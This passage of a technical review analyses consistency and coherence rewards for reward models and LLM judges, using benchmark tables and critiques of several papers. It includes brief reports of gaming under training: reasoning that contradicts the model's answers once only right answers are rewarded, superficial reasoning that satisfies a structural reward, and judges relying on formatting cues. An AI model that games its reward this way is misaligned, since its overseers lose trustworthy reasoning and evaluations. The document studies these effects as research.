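On RewardBench 2, a separate test of complete responses, the coherent models scored 6.6, 8.5 and 5.8 points higher than the standard versions for Qwen base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. For the three base models whose standard versions scored above 65, the changes were only −1.1, +1.0 and +0.8. Nikulkov writes that the method consistently beats the alternatives at larger scale, but it lost points at 14 billion parameters. The terms may help weaker reward models generalise, but there is little evidence here that they help strong ones.

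Partial scores can also help locate the first mistake in a mathematical solution. ProcessBench tests this with an F1 score that combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A coherent model trained on mathematics averaged 44.9, while the best competitor that also learned only from final answers averaged 43.2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for every step averaged 73.5, so coherence provides only part of the benefit of those labels.

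### What happens at large weights

Nikulkov also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each term alone at different weights.

| Weight | Smoothness, final | Smoothness, middle | Lookahead, final | Lookahead, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.4% | 55.3% | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 65.4% |

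At a weight of 10, the smoothness term cut final accuracy to 87.3%. The weights look small partly because both terms are summed over tokens. For a 500-token response, a lookahead weight of 0.1 multiplies the average squared gap by 50.

Final accuracy falls even though the targets are detached, because the same parameters produce the early and final scores. Middle accuracy eventually falls too, probably because the early scores are then trained to predict a worse final score.

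According to Nikulkov, accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient, but the published figures show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. At a weight of 1, it was 72.8% with it and 83.8% without it. Either the captions of the two tables were swapped, or the stop-gradient did not protect accuracy in these runs.

### Consistency terms that rely on the label

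A smoothness term penalizes score changes equally at every token, although some tokens should change the score more than others. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the next token has a probability of 0.95. The expected reward before the token is 0.95 times the expected reward after it, plus 0.05 times the average expected reward after the alternatives. The expected rewards before and after the token can therefore differ by at most 0.05, so a predictable token should barely change the score.

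Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, build a term on this idea. For the preferred response of a pair, it is

L_reg = −Σ p_k · (q_k · log q_{k−1} + q_{k−1} · log q_k)

Here p_k is the probability that a separate language model assigns to token k, and q_k is a number between 0 and 1 obtained by comparing the score after token k with the average score along the other response. For the rejected response, 1 − q_k replaces q_k. Training treats the factors in front of the logarithms as fixed weights. The total loss is 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.1 times this consistency term.

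Despite its name, this is an accuracy term for partial responses, with extra weight on those whose neighbours already fit the label. Its minimum is at q = 1 for every part of a preferred response, as the label requires. It does not measure disagreement between neighbouring scores. For a token with p = 1 in a preferred response, the loss is 0.69 when both neighbours have q = 0.5, even though they agree perfectly, and only 0.52 when they have 0.6 and 0.9.

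The ablations separate the effects of these components. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking complete responses, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 examples.

| Term added to the baseline | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Absolute gap between neighbouring scores | 73.3% |
| Labels on partial responses, weighted by token probability | 73.5% |
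| Labels on partial responses, weighted by the neighbour's score | 75.2% |
| Labels with both weights | 75.8% |

The absolute gap is the only pure coherence term here, and it added just 0.3 points. Most of the gain came from weighting each label by the neighbour's score. Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so weighting by a partial response's own score might work as well, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that. They also do not report how much results vary between random seeds. The same baseline scored 69.5% in its original publication and 73.0% when they reproduced it, a larger difference than that between the first and last rows.

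With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method raised accuracy from 86.3% to 86.8%. When Zhou and colleagues instead averaged the scores after the last few tokens, giving the final one the most weight, the method raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%. The gain was therefore larger when better partial scores helped to rank complete responses.

### From outcome rewards to step-by-step guidance

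Scores for partial responses matter most when a reward model guides a response while it is being written. In reward-guided search, a language model proposes several continuations, the one the reward model scores highest is kept, and the process repeats. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Outcomes to Processes* that existing reward models are poorly suited to this. The models gave the preferred response the higher score only 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50.

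Xie and colleagues propose a requirement they call score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, then each of its openings must score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. They argue that a search guided by a reward model that meets this requirement always finds the highest-scoring response, because every opening of that response scores highest among openings of its length.

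This leaves out ties. Suppose responses that begin with "Yes" can score 10 or 0, and the only response that begins with "No" scores 6. "Yes" must score at least as high as "No" because 10 beats 6, and "No" must score at least as high as "Yes" because 6 beats 0, so the two openings tie. A search that breaks the tie by choosing "No" can't reach the response that scores 10.

Score consistency also conflicts with Nikulkov's property. If the two "Yes" responses are equally likely, the expected final score is 5 after "Yes" and 6 after "No". A good prediction of the outcome would break the tie that score consistency requires and steer the search away from the best response.

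Xie and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same random length, keep the label of the full pair, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss. Training this way is the accuracy-only control missing from Nikulkov's experiment. Because the loss is a log loss, its optimum reflects how often responses with one opening beat responses with another, not strict score consistency.

Used alone, this loss made reward-guided responses worse. For each combination of six search methods and two language models, GPT-4 judged how often the guided responses matched or beat ordinary responses from the same language model. The original reward model did better than the one trained on shortened pairs in 11 of the 12 combinations. One likely reason is that the better response often starts no better than the other one, which makes the label on the shortened pair misleading.

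The full method adds a reference reward model to filter the shortened pairs. It drops a pair if the reference model scores the wrong opening higher, and it gives more weight to pairs where the reference model's confidence is high. With this filter, the trained reward model beat the original in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. The rates are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 prompts and a sampling error of almost 3 points for each rate. At least some of these experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reference for a 2-billion-parameter reward model, so part of the gain may come from using a larger model.

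The gain also extended to complete responses. When a language model wrote 64 full responses and the reward model chose one, the rate rose from 71.7% to 77.7% for the smaller language model and from 70.3% to 75.0% for the larger one. But agreement between partial and full rankings improved only modestly, to about 65% after 50 tokens.

### Scoring paraphrases alike

The same response can also get different scores when only the wording of the instruction changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from 1 to 5. It used 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrased instructions, and counted how often the same recording got a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another. When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite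 gave both failing and passing scores to 61% of recordings.

Two smaller models trained specifically to score robot recordings contradicted themselves on only 9% and 11% of recordings. They were also the most accurate, so training on labels may bring much of this stability. But the benchmark may favor these models because its recordings come from the same group that trained them. Among general models, the more accurate model was not always the more stable one. When only synonyms changed, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 0.68 and contradicted itself on 27% of recordings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average error of 1.00 but did so on only 5%.

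In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to match labelled scores and added a penalty on the gap between its scores for an original and a paraphrase. One control used paraphrases as extra training data. They tested the models on the original RewardBench pairs and on versions changed in up to 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks.

| Category | Original pairs: standard | Original: extra data | Original: penalty | Changed pairs: standard | Changed: extra data | Changed: penalty |
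|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

Compared with standard training, the penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It raised accuracy on the changed pairs in three categories but lowered it in Safety. Training on extra data is a fairer comparison because it also uses paraphrases. Compared with that, the penalty raised accuracy on the changed pairs by 0.5 to 3.1 points and lowered it on the original pairs by 0.3 to 2.5 points.

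Wu and colleagues emphasise the drop in accuracy from original to changed pairs, which makes the penalty look better. In Chat Hard, the drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though accuracy fell on both kinds of pair.

Some of the lost accuracy may have come from a formatting cue that the model should not have used. In RewardBench's math questions, every preferred solution puts its answer in a box and every rejected one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. This cue cannot explain most of the loss, though, because the penalty reduced accuracy on original pairs least in Reasoning, the category that contains these questions.

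The penalty also helped with types of changes the reward model had not been trained on. In Chat Hard, it reduced the accuracy drop from 17.1 to 8.9 points on changes other than paraphrases, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on paraphrases.

### Learning less from unstable preferences

Instability can also tell us which labels to trust. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make small edits to the preferred response, such as removing bullet points, repetition or confident phrases. For mathematics and code, the edits must keep every number. If the model's preference depends on such features, training reduces the weight of that pair:

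weight = max(0.1, 1 − average change in the score gap − flip penalty)

Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. If removing the bullet points lowers the first score to 2.4, the gap changes by 0.6, and the pair gets 0.4 times its usual weight. The flip penalty applies when an edit reverses the preference. The method reduces how much the model learns from pairs with unstable scores, but it does not penalise instability directly.

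Unlike the paraphrase penalty, this improved the ranking of ordinary complete responses. The table shows accuracy for two reward models. The hard pairs in RM-Bench are those where superficial features are a poor guide to quality.

| Test | 4B, standard | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, standard | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
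| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The gains were largest on the hard pairs, although 50.0% is no better than guessing between two responses. They were smaller for the larger model and almost disappeared on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues report no variation between seeds.

The weights must be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with standard training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which features to rely on, so its instability is a poor predictor of which pairs will mislead it later.

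They also tried adding a Bradley-Terry loss on the edited pairs, which reduced average accuracy over the three tests from 74.9% to 74.4% when the loss had a weight of 0.1, and to 73.8% at 0.3. So in this setting, using the edits as extra labelled examples was worse than using them only to set weights. They did not compare the weighting with a direct penalty like Wu and colleagues', so it is unclear which makes better use of the same edits.

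### Does the policy improve?

A more consistent reward model is useful mainly if it leads to a better policy, the model that trains on its scores. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), an early comparison, trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on StackExchange data, one with a standard reward model and the other with a more consistent one. People rated the second model's responses as more useful, but relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues class this work as data augmentation, so it supports making reward models consistent but does not show that a separate term is needed.

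Wu and colleagues report that, in their best case, responses chosen by their penalised reward model, or produced by a policy trained with it, won 59% of comparisons with those from a standard reward model. This suggests that lower accuracy on the original pairs need not lead to worse responses. A policy produces many responses unlike the reward model's training data, and for these a robust score may matter more than a few points of accuracy on a test that resembles that data.

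The policy results for the partial-response terms are weaker. Zhou and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of eight responses and trained a policy on those pairs. On about 500 prompts, a third reward model rated the new policy's response better 50.6% of the time and the baseline's better 47.3% of the time. The difference is about 16 prompts, which could easily be chance.

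Nikulkov found no difference in quality after reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm that normally trains a separate value model. A Gemini judge preferred the policy trained with the coherent reward model on 33.7% of prompts and the one trained with the standard reward model on 34.3%. The rest were ties or verdicts that depended on the order of the responses. Because the coherent reward model already predicts the final score from partial responses, it can replace the value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. But the judge assessed a version that still trained a small add-on to the reward model, and that version saved memory but not time. The only evidence that the faster version matches the standard one in quality is scores from another reward model.

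## What do consistency rewards add to judges that write out verdicts?

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment and then a verdict. Consistency rewards can make such judges contradict themselves less often, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy more than good labels do. Some rewards described as consistency rewards are accuracy terms, because they compare the judge's output with a label.

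A reward model that scores each response separately has the same preference whichever response comes first. A generative judge reads both responses in one prompt, so swapping them changes its input, and the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will still prefer the same response.

### How judges contradict themselves

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tested how much the order of two responses affects which one Qwen3-4B, a small language model, prefers. On RewardBench, the model chose the better response 78.6% of the time when it saw each pair in one order, but it chose the better response in both orders for only 69.7% of pairs. If it is equally accurate in each order, its preference must reverse for about 18% of pairs.

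A judge's scores can also conflict with its direct comparisons. In an example from *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 assessed two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe". It scored one version 6 and the other 8, but called them a tie when it compared them directly. Both versions had dropped the words about the globe, which DeepSeek-V3 treated as an important loss in one and a minor change in the other.

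Across eight existing models, scores and direct comparisons agreed only 46% to 61% of the time. Coarse scores may explain part of this, since a judge that slightly prefers one response may still give both a 7.

A judge's verdicts on single rules can also conflict with its verdict on the whole set. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each judge assessed every rule in a separate prompt and then the whole set at once. A response that breaks any one rule breaks the set. With two randomly chosen rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57, in 40% to 80%.

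When the judges had to write a verdict on every rule before the final one, the final verdict almost always matched their list, so they were not simply bad at combining verdicts. But they judged an individual rule differently, and nearly always more leniently, when other rules surrounded it. Requiring the list reduced conflicts with the separate verdicts for three judges and increased them for two, so it did not solve the problem.

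A judge's verdict can contradict the reasons it wrote just before. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a judge only for giving the reasons that people give. With no reward for its verdicts, the judge began to write verdicts that did not fit its reasoning.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

ConsistRM trains a judge on its own majority verdicts. The judge evaluates each pair of responses eight times, writing a critique and a verdict each time. A verdict counts as −1 if it favors the first response and +1 if it favors the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, called a pseudo-label because no person supplied it.

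Suppose five of the eight current attempts favor the first response and three favor the second, for an average of −0.25. If three of the four earlier pseudo-labels favored the second response, their average is 0.5. The two averages sum to 0.25, so the new pseudo-label favors the second response, even though most current attempts favor the first. The three attempts that match the new pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive −1. A matching attempt receives a further 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the rest.

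Both rewards are coherence terms, since neither compares a verdict with a human label. Liang and colleagues still used human labels to choose the training data, although they describe the method as working without human annotation. They started from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and removed every pair on which all eight of the model's attempts matched the human label.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

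| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Human labels | 72.5% |
| Majority of current attempts | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without the critique reward | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM without the current attempts | 72.3% |
| ConsistRM without earlier pseudo-labels | 70.4% |

Without the critique reward, pseudo-labels did about as well as human labels, so ConsistRM's advantage over human labels depends on that reward. Liang and colleagues did not try adding the critique reward to training on human labels. That experiment would show directly whether the reward is redundant alongside an accuracy term.

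The table also has conflicting results for the critique reward. Adding it to the full pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.5%, but adding it to the majority of current attempts (the last row) lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Perhaps the critique reward helps only when the pseudo-labels are stable. The differences could also be mostly chance, since Liang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between random seeds.

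ConsistRM beat training on human labels with all four base models, by 1.0 to 1.6 points and by about 1.3 on average, slightly less than the 1.5 reported in the abstract. With Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the gain came from JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons that counts an answer as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses in either order. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 5.0 points, while no other test changed by more than 0.4. The training seems to have made this judge less sensitive to order rather than generally better at telling good responses from bad ones.

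The RewardBench results for Qwen3-4B support this. The last column estimates how often the preference reverses, again assuming equal accuracy in each order.

| Training | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders | Estimated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 69.7% | 18% |
| Human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 17% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 12% |

Training on human labels hardly reduced the reversals, so the coherence terms were not redundant for this outcome. However, the reward never compares verdicts across the two orders, so a judge that always chose the first response would agree with itself on all eight attempts and earn the full answer reward. This leaves it unclear why ConsistRM reduced reversals, or whether it would do so reliably. The comparison also lacks an obvious control, training on every pair in both orders with the human label.

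The pseudo-labels matched the human labels 80% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps, so the answer reward was close to an ordinary accuracy reward with some noise. The errors seem to have done little harm, since average accuracy was almost the same (73.3%) when Liang and colleagues removed the pairs with wrong pseudo-labels and trained again.

### Making the whole rule set agree with its parts

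*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* instead rewards the judge for agreeing with the base model's separate verdicts on each rule. A frozen copy of Gemma-4-31B gives 114 of these verdicts for each conversation, two per rule. The judge then gives a verdict on the whole set of rules, and its reward is the estimated probability that this verdict matches the separate ones combined. Two further rewards require the judge to list a verdict for every rule and to make its final verdict agree with that list. A penalty discourages the judge from changing its verdicts on individual rules, since it could otherwise become consistent by changing those instead of its verdict on the whole set.

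The share of new conversations with conflicting verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set, which the training was meant to change, but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. It still used "yes", "no" and "unsure", and its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

This makes the judge more accurate only where the single-rule verdicts are right. The judge may be more careful when it has only one rule to check. In one conversation, a passenger who had been drinking asked whether she should take over from a drunker driver, and the AI told her to. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation, apparently correctly, when it checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behavior, but it found none when it checked the whole set of rules.

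In other cases, the verdict given with the whole set of rules is easier to defend. A user who felt unreal asked for proof of being alive, and the AI suggested, among other things, gently touching the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex. When Gemma-4-31B was given only the rule on preventing imminent harm, it judged that this broke the rule. When given the whole set, it put more weight on the AI's advice to see a doctor and found no violation.

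Combining many single-rule verdicts also magnifies their errors. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation for 2% of rules, independently of one another. If a response breaks none of the 57 rules, the judge will still report at least one violation 68% of the time. This could partly explain why conflicts increase as the rule set gets larger, and it means the more lenient verdict on the whole set is sometimes correct.

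This problem affects training through the reward. Suppose the frozen model gives one "yes" and one "no" on each of three rules, and two "no" verdicts on each of the other 54. The estimated probability that no rule is broken is 0.5³, or 0.125. "Yes" therefore earns 0.875 and "no" earns 0.125, which strongly encourages reporting a violation even though the frozen model was only uncertain about three rules.

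Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as "be creative" and "be warm", where reading a single rule strictly may be unreasonable. But style rules do not account for all the conflicts. Every judge was inconsistent in at least a fifth of conversations even when the verdict on the whole set of rules only had to include violations of the 20 highest-ranking ones.

According to the study, training the single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set would be equally valid. Consistency alone cannot determine which verdict should change, so whoever writes the rules has to choose. The study also had a language model rewrite the rules while leaving the judge unchanged. The two best rewrites added explicit priorities and exemptions. With them, 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while about 4% went the other way. Some of the original conflicts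 therefore came from rules that did not specify which should prevail, and a coherence reward would have hidden that ambiguity without resolving it.

### A consistency reward that checks labels

FairJudge trains a judge first on worked examples of judgments, then on pairs of better and worse judgments, and finally with reinforcement learning. The last stage uses what Yang and colleagues call a consistency reward, meant to make the judge's scores agree with its direct comparisons. They describe this reward in the main text as favoring groups of judgments that fit together, but the formulas in their appendix never compare two of the judge's outputs.

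Three terms reward accuracy. If the reference scores for two responses are g₁ and g₂, a direct comparison earns 2 when its verdict matches their order and 0 otherwise. A score for the first response earns 2 minus its distance from g₁, but never less than 0. A short answer that gives only a label earns 2 if it exactly matches the reference label.

A judge that contradicts itself can even earn a higher reward than a consistent one. Suppose the reference scores for two responses are 8 and 6. One judge gives both responses a 7 but says the first is better. It earns 1 for each score and 2 for the comparison, or 4 in total. Another judge gives both a 7 and consistently calls them a tie, but earns only 2, for its scores.

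A judge that earned the maximum reward would still avoid these contradictions. The same reference scores determine every label, so a judge that matched every label would score the responses 8 and 6 and prefer the first, as the redundancy argument implies.

In practice, FairJudge is still far from that optimum. Its scores agreed with its direct comparisons 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the model it started from. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explicit consistency training in the third stage, but they did not measure this agreement without that stage, so the improvement could have come from either of the first two.

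Removing the third stage lowered accuracy, measured as agreement with reference verdicts, by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three tests. On the test with human verdicts, which is the most independent of the training data, agreement was 74.5% without the third stage and 76.8% with it. The reward is based on comparing answers with references, so this is evidence that more accuracy training helped, not that a coherence term did.

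### Rewarding the reasons people give

A judge can reach the right verdict for poor reasons. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which people compared two sets of advertisements, with a 100-character limit, for a game called Tips. They preferred the second set, partly because the first left out the product's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second set. But o3 identified three of the four points that people had made, while o3-mini identified none and praised the emojis and formatting instead.

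Wang and colleagues measure how much a judge's reasons overlap with human ones, which they call rationale consistency. They took people's written explanations for their preferences in HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break them into separate, specific reasons, usually removing vague remarks. They kept cases with three to seven reasons. The judge lists its own reasons, and another language model matches them to the human ones, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one other, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several human reasons. Rationale consistency is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of human reasons.

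The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, but a perfect score was not always possible because judges could list only five reasons. When people had given seven, a judge could score at most 5/7, or 0.71. Judges also got no credit for good reasons that the annotators missed. The measure is at least stable, since two different matching models gave almost identical scores.

Like FairJudge's reward, this one compares an output with a label, so it is an accuracy term for reasons. In training, the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is correct, the reward is the average precision of the reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the two matching reasons came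 first, it would be 0.5.

Multiplying the two parts also discourages conflict between a judge's reasons and its verdict. The human reasons support the human verdict, so a judge that matches both is unlikely to contradict itself.

Wang and colleagues compared this reward with one that scored only the verdict, keeping the rest of the training the same.

| Base model | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, verdict and reasons | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, verdict and reasons |
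|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

During training, judges rewarded for their reasons gave verdicts about as accurate as those of judges rewarded only for their verdicts, but they did clearly better on other tests. The verdict-only judges were not given the human reasons, so this gain shows the value of richer labels. It is not evidence about the effect of penalising disagreement between a judge's own outputs.

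Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, the match with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding reasons as well raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, the match fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with verdicts alone and rose only to 0.25 with both rewards. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other grew from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training, but fell almost to zero when training also rewarded reasons.

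Wang and colleagues conclude that their method makes the judge's reasoning genuinely match human judgment. But the reward would not detect a judge that picked a winner first and then listed the reasons people would probably give. One could test whether the stated reasons affect the verdict by removing the flaw the judge cites, for instance by shortening an advertisement that was over the limit, and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

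The better judge led to a better policy, at least in creative writing. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model against each judge and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests. The creative writing score was 62.0% with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons, a difference well outside the reported margins of error. On the other requests, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins. They report only one result for each judge, so we don't know how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

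## Is a consistency reward redundant when training already rewards right answers and use of evidence?

A consistency reward is not redundant when training rewards only right answers. Such training can make a model's reasoning contradict its answers more often, and a consistency reward reverses most of that increase, though it improves accuracy much less reliably. It is unclear whether a consistency reward is still needed once training also rewards the use of evidence, because none of the five studies discussed here removes a pure consistency term from an objective that also rewards both right answers and use of evidence.

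### Two kinds of term called "consistency"

Papers use "consistency" for two kinds of comparison. A structural term compares parts of a model's output with one another, such as its reasoning with its answer, so it is a coherence term in the sense used so far. An evidential term compares the output with material in the prompt, such as a document or an image. It needs no label for the right answer, but it is not a coherence term because the material comes from outside the model.

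Suppose the barometer falls and it then rains. The model writes one line of reasoning and an answer. The evidential term depends only on whether the model read the barometer correctly.

| Reasoning | Answer | Right answer? | Evidential | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barometer is falling, which means rain | Rain | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| The barometer is rising, which means dry weather | Dry | No | Fail | Pass |
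| The barometer is rising, which means dry weather | Rain | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| The barometer is falling, which means dry weather | Rain | Yes | Pass | Fail |

In the last row, the model earns the full answer reward and the full evidential reward, even though its reasoning leads to the opposite answer. A structural term could correct this contradiction, which the other two rewards don't penalize.

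If the evidential term checked every claim in the reasoning, including the claim that a falling barometer means dry weather, the last row would fail. Reasoning that passed every check would then support the right answer, as long as the evidence did, and a structural term would be redundant at the optimum. So in theory, whether a structural term is redundant depends on how much of the reasoning the evidential term checks.

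### Right answers that contradict the reasoning

In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. When they rewarded the model only for choosing exactly the right options, its accuracy on the law questions rose from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of responses whose reasoning agreed with the final answer fell from 92.3% to 69.3%. In some responses, the model endorsed several options in its reasoning but included only some of them in its answer. In others, it settled on one option in its reasoning and then gave a different one as its answer.

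Their consistency reward uses a second Qwen2.5 model of the same size, without further training, to read the reasoning and list the options that are correct according to it. The model in training is penalized if this list differs from its answer, or if the reasoning contains no clear judgment. The second model has to understand a sentence such as "option B is invalid", but it doesn't need to know any law, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is legally correct.

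Before applying the consistency reward, Lin and colleagues briefly trained the model on 500 questions, rewarding it for discussing one option at a time. They also split easy questions into separate statements and regrouped these into harder questions. They trained versions with and without the regrouped questions, so the table shows the effect of the consistency training (the short stage and the consistency reward together) in both settings. The figures are averages over law and medicine.

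| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning agrees with answer | Correct and in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Answer reward, consistency training | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Answer reward, regrouped questions | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Answer reward, regrouped questions, consistency training | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The 7.5% improvement in final accuracy reported in the abstract is the increase from 51.4% to 58.9% in the last column. Plain accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. With the original questions, consistency training lowered plain accuracy by 1.8 points, though each accuracy figure has a sampling error of nearly 1 point.

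Between the first and last rows, right answers on the 2,114 law questions fell from 1,236 to 1,192. Right answers that contradicted the reasoning fell from 285 to 42, while wrong answers that agreed with it rose from 513 to 840. The model mostly gained agreement between its reasoning and its answers, whether or not the answers were right.

The consistency training was therefore clearly not redundant for this outcome, though it may have been for accuracy. Training on the regrouped questions also raised agreement by 6.9 points without any consistency reward. These questions are harder to answer by a shortcut, such as spotting one correct option and guessing the rest, so better accuracy training can provide some of the benefit of a coherence term.

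A model can also satisfy a structural reward by writing reasoning with little in it to contradict. When Lin and colleagues left out the short first stage, the responses became much shorter and more superficial. Training with a weaker checker also led to simpler reasoning and poorer responses. That checker, with 1.5 billion parameters, caught only 40% of the contradictions that a much larger model found, while the 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94%. The full method seems to have avoided this problem. People who had passed the relevant professional exams rated the correctness of its responses, including the reasoning, at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for training on answers alone. They rated only 50 responses, so this is weak evidence of better reasoning.

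### Penalising unsteady solutions

A structural term can also compare the steps of a solution. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used an algorithm called GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the average for that problem. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, a 0/1 reward for the final answer gives the model nothing to learn from.

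Their method, PROGRS, adds a bonus from a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The method takes these estimates in groups of three. If a group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its score is

0.4μ + 0.6μ · e^(−2σ/μ)

and the score of the whole solution is the average over its groups. The exponential is the coherence penalty, since it shrinks the score when the estimates differ. Three estimates of 0.7 give a score of 0.70, while 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.54.

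The formula doesn't depend on the order of the estimates, so a solution whose estimates rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 also scores 0.54. But a good process reward model should raise its estimate when a step resolves the main difficulty. The penalty therefore discourages some changes that reflect real progress.

PROGRS uses a separate component, outcome-conditioned centring, to handle solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. For each problem, it subtracts the wrong solutions' average score from each of their scores, so their bonuses average zero. One problem was to find the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is about 0.81. Its solution scored 0.736 and the average for wrong solutions was 0.643, so centring cut its bonus to 0.093. The coherence penalty could do little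 here because the estimates hardly varied.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues removed each of the two components in turn and kept the other. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when training used eight attempts per problem.

| Test | Answer reward only | Full PROGRS | Without the coherence penalty | Without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 48.8 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 71.8 | 67.8 |
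| MinervaMath | 14.6 | 22.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 30.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 8.3 |

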